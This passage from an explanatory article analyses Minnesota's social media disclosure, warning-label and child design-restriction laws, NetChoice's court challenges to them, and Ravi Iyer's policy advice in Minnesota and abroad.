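The law's history gives NetChoice some support. The original bill would have made platforms rank content by two things, and the enacted law makes them explain how they treat those same two things. It is reasonable to infer that supporters hoped publicity would push companies toward ranking that way. But New York presumably hoped that calorie counts would change what restaurants sold, and its rule survived in court. NetChoice would need to show pressure beyond the embarrassment of an accurate disclosure, such as a threat by Ellison to investigate companies whose ranking methods he disliked.

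In *Moody*, the Supreme Court also left open whether the First Amendment protects algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online." JOLT Digest, from Harvard's Journal of Law & Technology, argued that TikTok's algorithm fits that description if the allegations in Illinois's lawsuit against the company are true. Iyer describes engagement optimization in similar terms. But most large platforms also demote posts that break their rules, so their algorithms may not respond "solely" to user behavior. Minnesota's quality disclosure also makes this argument harder for the state to use, because a company's own judgments of quality are the part of ranking that most resembles editing.

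### Vagueness, trade secrets and worldwide data

NetChoice also says the law is too vague, and MediaPost reports that the group singles out the phrase "the quality of content." The 2024 bill referred to users' perceptions of quality, but legislators later shortened the wording. The experiment disclosure requirement still refers to content that users "indicate to be high or low quality." A court could read the two provisions together and conclude that both refer to users' opinions, or it could decide that legislators used different words because they meant different things.

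Jane Kirtley, a media law professor at the University of Minnesota, told the Star Tribune that vagueness challenges have succeeded before, because people who can't tell what a law forbids may censor themselves. In the warning-label case, NetChoice attacks the definition of a social media platform that both laws share. The Minnesota Attorney General replied that a law doesn't need mathematical certainty and that courts tolerate more vagueness when there are no criminal penalties. His lawyers also pointed out that NetChoice had named the members it thought the definition covered. That is a good response on who must comply, but it doesn't clarify what "quality" means.

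NetChoice (2025) bases its trade secrets claim on a different part of the Constitution, arguing that forcing companies to reveal valuable secrets takes their property without just compensation. There is a precedent involving tobacco, the industry to which Ellison's lawyers compare social media. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. NetChoice overstates its case when it says websites would have to disclose their algorithms to the public, since the law requires explanations rather than the algorithms themselves. But companies must explain how they weight quality and preferences against other signals. Competitors could learn something from that, though how much depends on how detailed an explanation the state demands.

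Like CCIA in 2024, NetChoice warns that the disclosures would help bad actors. The risk is most obvious for interaction limits. Spammers who know that a platform blocks accounts after 100 messages an hour can program each account to stop at 99. They could probably find the limit by experimenting, but the disclosure would save them that work.

NetChoice's final objection is that companies must "hand over data from all over the world." The percentile figures do cover account holders everywhere, because the law limits the word "user" to Minnesotans but not "account holder." But companies have to publish only summary statistics, not personal data, and a worldwide figure may be easier to produce than one for Minnesota alone. NetChoice argues that the requirement still unjustifiably burdens interstate and international commerce. Such claims became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court allowed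 California to ban the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in cramped pens, even though most of those pigs were in other states. The worldwide scope may be a bigger problem for Minnesotans, who would learn little about their own state from the figures.

### Challenging the whole law

*Moody* could also slow NetChoice down. The Supreme Court sent the Florida and Texas cases back without finally deciding whether the laws were constitutional, because the lower courts had concentrated on feeds such as Facebook's and had not considered what else the laws might cover, such as direct messages. To strike down a whole law under the First Amendment, a court has to consider the law's full range of applications and find that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the constitutional ones.

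In Minnesota that would mean examining five disclosures across a dozen or more quite different services. A limit on private messages on Discord raises different issues from the weight Facebook gives to quality in its feed. NetChoice could lose its challenge to the whole law and still win on the ranking disclosure, if it challenges that provision separately.

Florida's case shows how long this can take. According to NetChoice, the Supreme Court sent it back on July 1, 2024, and the trade groups filed a new complaint that November. Almost two years after the Supreme Court's decision, the judge refused to decide the case for either side without a trial, partly because the parties still disagreed about the facts (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida, *Order Denying Summary Judgment*, 2026).

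In the last known update on the Minnesota case, MPR News reported on April 29, 2026, that the judge had not yet ruled. By then the law had been in effect for almost ten months.

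## Advice to other governments and Minnesota's later laws, 2024 to 2026

Two months after Minnesota enacted its disclosure law, Iyer drew on it to advise other governments in the op-ed that he and Rausch reprinted. He recommended that they regulate design and not just content moderation, stop letting companies decide for themselves whether their platforms are safe, and treat every law as part of a "long-term battle."

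A court soon gave the first lesson some support. Fast (2025) reported in the Neely Center's newsletter, *Neely Ethics and Tech Update*, that Judge Edward J. Davila had upheld most of SB 976, a California law that bans "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Iyer said the ruling dealt with the functional parts of algorithms and respected free speech. Outsiders had cited the center's research on that distinction in briefs to the court, but this doesn't show that the judge relied on it.

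In 2024 Iyer stressed that design rules don't depend on content, but in February 2025 the Minnesota Attorney General's Office concluded that such rules must also focus on "function, rather than expression." A ban on autoplay easily meets that requirement, but HF 4400's rule about how to rank posts might not.

Iyer illustrated the second lesson with the European Union's Digital Services Act, complaining that it requires risk assessments but doesn't specify how to carry them out. He wanted companies to meet "independently established definitions of safety" but didn't say who should establish them. The Minnesota law he was praising has no such definition, since it lets each company describe its own methods. Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute was more positive about the European assessments. According to Fast, he saw them as a foundation for accountability that needed better data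 and closer attention to design.

In 2026, Minnesota adopted almost exactly the narrower ban for minors that Iyer had suggested.

### Iyer's work outside Minnesota

Iyer has testified, advised and commented on social media policy in many places, but no known record shows that he drafted another government's law. Much of the evidence comes from USC Marshall, Fast's newsletter and Iyer's own *Eight Policy Principles to Guide our Relationship with Digital Technology* (2025). The best independent record is *Oral evidence* (2026), a transcript of his appearance before the British House of Commons' Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

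| Place | What Iyer did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Testified on the Digital Choice Act | Fast |
| British Parliament | Testified in June 2026 | Science, Innovation and Technology Committee |
| Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Was due to advise on measuring and improving users' experiences | USC Marshall |
| Indonesia | His center worked with the government on a child safety policy | Iyer |
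| US Federal Trade Commission | Gave an invited talk | USC Marshall |
| European Union | Spoke at a webinar on codes of conduct under the Digital Services Act | Fast |
| Washington State | Commented on a bill, SB 5708, in a radio interview | Fast |
| Kenya and Ghana | Nothing documented; a partner group, Build Up, talked to the governments | USC Marshall |

Some of these links are weaker than they sound. USC Marshall wrote in 2024 that Iyer "will advise" Ofcom as it implemented Britain's Online Safety Act, but it is unclear whether he did. His talk at the Federal Trade Commission was about countering "dark patterns," design tricks that lead people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, and there is no sign that it led to a rule. The USC Marshall article also claimed that the design code was gaining favor with policymakers in Kenya, where only Build Up had met with the government.

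In May 2025, Iyer wrote that Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina were strongly considering minimum design standards, and that he and his colleagues were working with partners to spread such standards. Vermont and Nebraska enacted design codes within weeks, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. The Vermont Senate Committee on Institutions lists written testimony on the state's bill from more than a dozen people and groups but none from Iyer, though he may have helped in some other way. In California, he joined an advisory council for CITED, a group concerned with disinformation and elections, but his only known connection to SB 976 is his center's research.

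His testimony in Utah is better documented and reflects a change in his priorities. Utah's Digital Choice Act requires platforms to let users move their data and connections to competing services. In 2026, when British MPs asked what companies should disclose, Iyer first suggested the results of product experiments, which Minnesota's 2024 law covers in part. He then called Utah's approach a better answer because new competitors would experiment more openly. He also said outside pressure was leading companies to do less internal research. If he is right, a law like Minnesota's could lead companies to run fewer of the experiments it is meant to make public.

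### Iyer's case for an age limit

On June 15, 2026, the British government announced plans to ban children under 16 from platforms expected to include TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, according to the University of Oxford (2026). Nine days later, Iyer told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he supported an age limit of 16 but wanted it to depend on a platform's design. Governments would presume that platforms harm children, and a company could serve children under 16 once it showed that its product lacked certain features. He cited a law in Indonesia and a proposal in Canada.

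When asked which features legislation should remove first, he named engagement-based algorithms, then infinite scroll and autoplay, then like counts and "streaks," which reward people for using an app every day. He also listed posts that disappear within hours.

With a list like this, a regulator can check whether a product meets the kind of independent safety standards Iyer called for. But Iyer also told the committee that product managers will always design new features that increase use, so a product could meet the standards and still keep children up at night. He suggested measuring the outcome too. A government could restrict the platform children most often blame for lost sleep, then see whether they sleep more.

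The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked why Britain shouldn't just ban the harmful features for everyone. Iyer said this had "historically" not worked, because platforms argue over each feature, whereas an age limit makes companies prove they are safe. What happened to HF 4400 fits that account. But an age limit leaves a 17-year-old with the same endless feed. Iyer answered that people he knows at technology companies find it easier to win design changes for all users when governments threaten age limits. That is plausible but secondhand, and he didn't name a product that had changed.

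Several MPs doubted the evidence that social media causes harm. As in 2023, Iyer set aside the disputed average effect and argued that narrower effects, such as lost sleep and unwanted contact, are not controversial. He said companies' own experiments show that particular features make children use products more. Those experiments are good evidence about use, but for sleep he relied mainly on surveys in which about 45 percent of American teenagers said social media affected their sleep. Surveys can't show how much longer teenagers would sleep without autoplay. The MP Allison Gardner pointed out that children lose sleep for other reasons. Another MP, Maya Ellis, said funding for British youth services had fallen by about 70 percent, which might push children toward their screens. Iyer thought governments should address both problems.

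### The 2025 report and the warning labels

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office released a second report in February 2025. Ellison again credited Iyer, this time for "writing and research" that he called essential, and said that Alyssa Padmanabhan, a law clerk, had helped draft the section on existing laws. Most of the recommendations were similar to those of 2024, and the new ones were about AI. For example, the office wanted to stop companies from testing high-risk AI systems on young people and to keep vulnerable users from mistaking chatbots for humans.

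The office also added six model bills on deceptive design, age settings on devices, misuse of people's identities, moving between platforms, a tax on digital advertising, and phones in schools. Legislators had worried in 2024 about Minnesota acting alone, and the office hoped other states would use the same language.

Neither report listed warning labels among its main recommendations, but the Legislature adopted them in June 2025. NetChoice says the law requires a platform to show a mental health warning every time someone opens the service. The warning stays until the user leaves or acknowledges the potential for harm, and nobody can turn it off permanently. The requirement applies to adults as well as children. The state health department writes the requirements for the warning's text and replaced its first version within about three months.

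Iyer's connection to this law is indirect. One of its sponsors, Zack Stephenson, had introduced HF 4400, and the Minnesota Attorney General cites the 2024 report that Iyer helped write as part of the research behind the law. But the state's lawyers call the law a direct response to the US Surgeon General, and there is no evidence that Iyer worked on it.

NetChoice sued in April 2026, arguing that the law compels speech, burdens users' access to lawful speech and is too vague. It also pointed out that a federal judge had blocked a similar Colorado requirement, which covered only minors; Colorado's appeal was pending. The last known step in the case came on July 8, when Ellison's lawyers asked the court to dismiss it. They compared the label to a pamphlet on gun safety and suicide prevention that a Maryland county required gun dealers to hand out. A federal appeals court had treated that pamphlet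 as commercial speech.

The label is harder to defend than the statistics in the 2024 law, because it interrupts every visit and concerns a disputed scientific question. Ellison's 2025 report acknowledged that scientists had struggled to agree on whether technology helps or harms people on average, and NetChoice could quote that against him. The state's best reply is that the law requires a warning only about "potential" harm, and that some people can be at risk even when studies disagree about the average effect.

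### Two ways to bring back the dropped rules

In 2026 Minnesota legislators returned to binding design rules. HF 4138 became law on May 26 and takes effect on July 1, 2027. SF 4380, introduced in March, is not known to have passed.

| Idea dropped in 2024 | HF 4138, for children under 16 | SF 4380, for all users |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by expressed preferences | No | Yes |
| State formula for rate limits | No | No |
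| Strict privacy settings | Yes | No |
| Limits on endless feeds and autoplay | Yes, as a ban | No |
| Private lawsuits | Yes | Yes |

HF 4138 passed the House 132–2 and the Senate 66–0 (Griffith, 2026, *Walz signs bill enacting social media guardrails for Minnesota children*). The 2024 House vote was 70–61, but it was on a much larger bill, so the votes aren't strictly comparable. Still, covering only children probably made the rules easier to support.

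The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* bars platforms from giving children under 16 infinite scroll, autoplay, most push notifications, like counts, awards for heavy use, targeted advertising, or feeds based on their personal information. The children's accounts must have the strictest privacy settings. A parent must consent to the account, and the platform must offer the parent time limits. Families can sue, and can recover at least $10,000 if the violation was reckless or knowing. A platform that made reasonable efforts to comply is not liable. The act also adds a sixth disclosure to the 2024 law, an explanation of how the platform estimates users' ages.

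HF 4138 requires companies to estimate users' ages, which a law covering all users wouldn't need to do. Once a new user has spent 25 hours on a platform within six months, the company has 14 days to estimate the user's age from data it already collects. It may treat the user as 16 or older if it is at least 80 percent confident that this is true. After 50 hours it must estimate again, and the required confidence rises to 90 percent. If the company doesn't reach the required confidence, it must treat the user as a child. Companies don't have to estimate the ages of people whose accounts have been open for seven years.

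If a platform is 85 percent confident that each of 1,000 new users is at least 16, and its confidence is accurate, about 150 of them are children under 16. After 25 hours, the platform may treat all 1,000 as 16 or older. If it is no more confident after 50 hours, it must treat them all as children. The roughly 850 users who are at least 16 would then have 30 days to dispute the decision or get a parent's consent before losing their accounts.

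Iyer had advised the British committee to avoid this kind of strictness. He praised Australia for starting leniently, which he said took 30 percent of children off the platforms in four months, and warned that tagging older people as children would create "headaches." In 2025 he also urged lawmakers to remove parental consent requirements, writing that consent loses its meaning once parents give it routinely. HF 4138 requires a parent's consent even if a platform has removed every banned feature from children's accounts.

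The ban on personalized feeds also conflicts with the ranking rule in HF 4400. HF 4138 counts almost any record of a child's online activity as personal information, but exempts requests made during the current session. On a literal reading, if a 14-year-old asks an app for more posts about chess, the app can use her request only until she closes the app. The next day, she would have to ask again or follow particular accounts. *Better Feeds*, a Knight-Georgetown Institute report that Iyer's center co-authored, called the choice between today's default feeds and feeds without personalization a "false choice."

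So although HF 4138 bans most of the features Iyer listed for the MPs, it is not the law he would have written. The Minnesota House's *Restrictions on social media to safeguard underage users* names Peggy Scott, a Republican, and Erin Maye Quade, a Democrat, as the bill's sponsors. There is no evidence that Iyer helped draft the bill or testified for it.

The Minnesota law may not survive in court. NetChoice urged Walz to veto it and predicted that federal judges would block it before it took effect. Griffith reported that judges had struck down age-verification laws in Louisiana and Arkansas. But in June 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for Ohio in a case over its law restricting minors' use of social media. The technology blog Techdirt attributed that decision to "moral panic" (Masnick and Beadon). Google, Meta and TikTok are challenging a California ban on personalized feeds for children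 under 16, according to Calvert's *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided* (2026).

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026) is closer to Iyer's original proposals. It would require platforms that use personal data to make recommendations to set their algorithms, by default, to maximize "long-term user value," which the bill defines as outcomes that match people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. Companies would learn those preferences from surveys and explicit choices, not from clicks, viewing time or likes. They would also have to disclose what data their algorithms use and roughly how much weight each factor gets.

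Whenever a company changed an algorithm, it would have to keep some users on the old version for at least 12 months, compare the two groups and publish the results. An outside auditor would check the results every year. Iyer had told the British committee that experiments on mental health are difficult because the effects often take a long time to appear. A year-long comparison would catch more of them than a two-week test. At a penalty of $5,000 per user, a single violation affecting a million Minnesotans could cost a company $5 billion.

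The bill's central idea closely matches the advice in a report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which also wants platforms to use surveys and stated preferences to find out what people value over the long term. Iyer's ideas may have reached the bill through that report, but there is no evidence that he worked on the bill.
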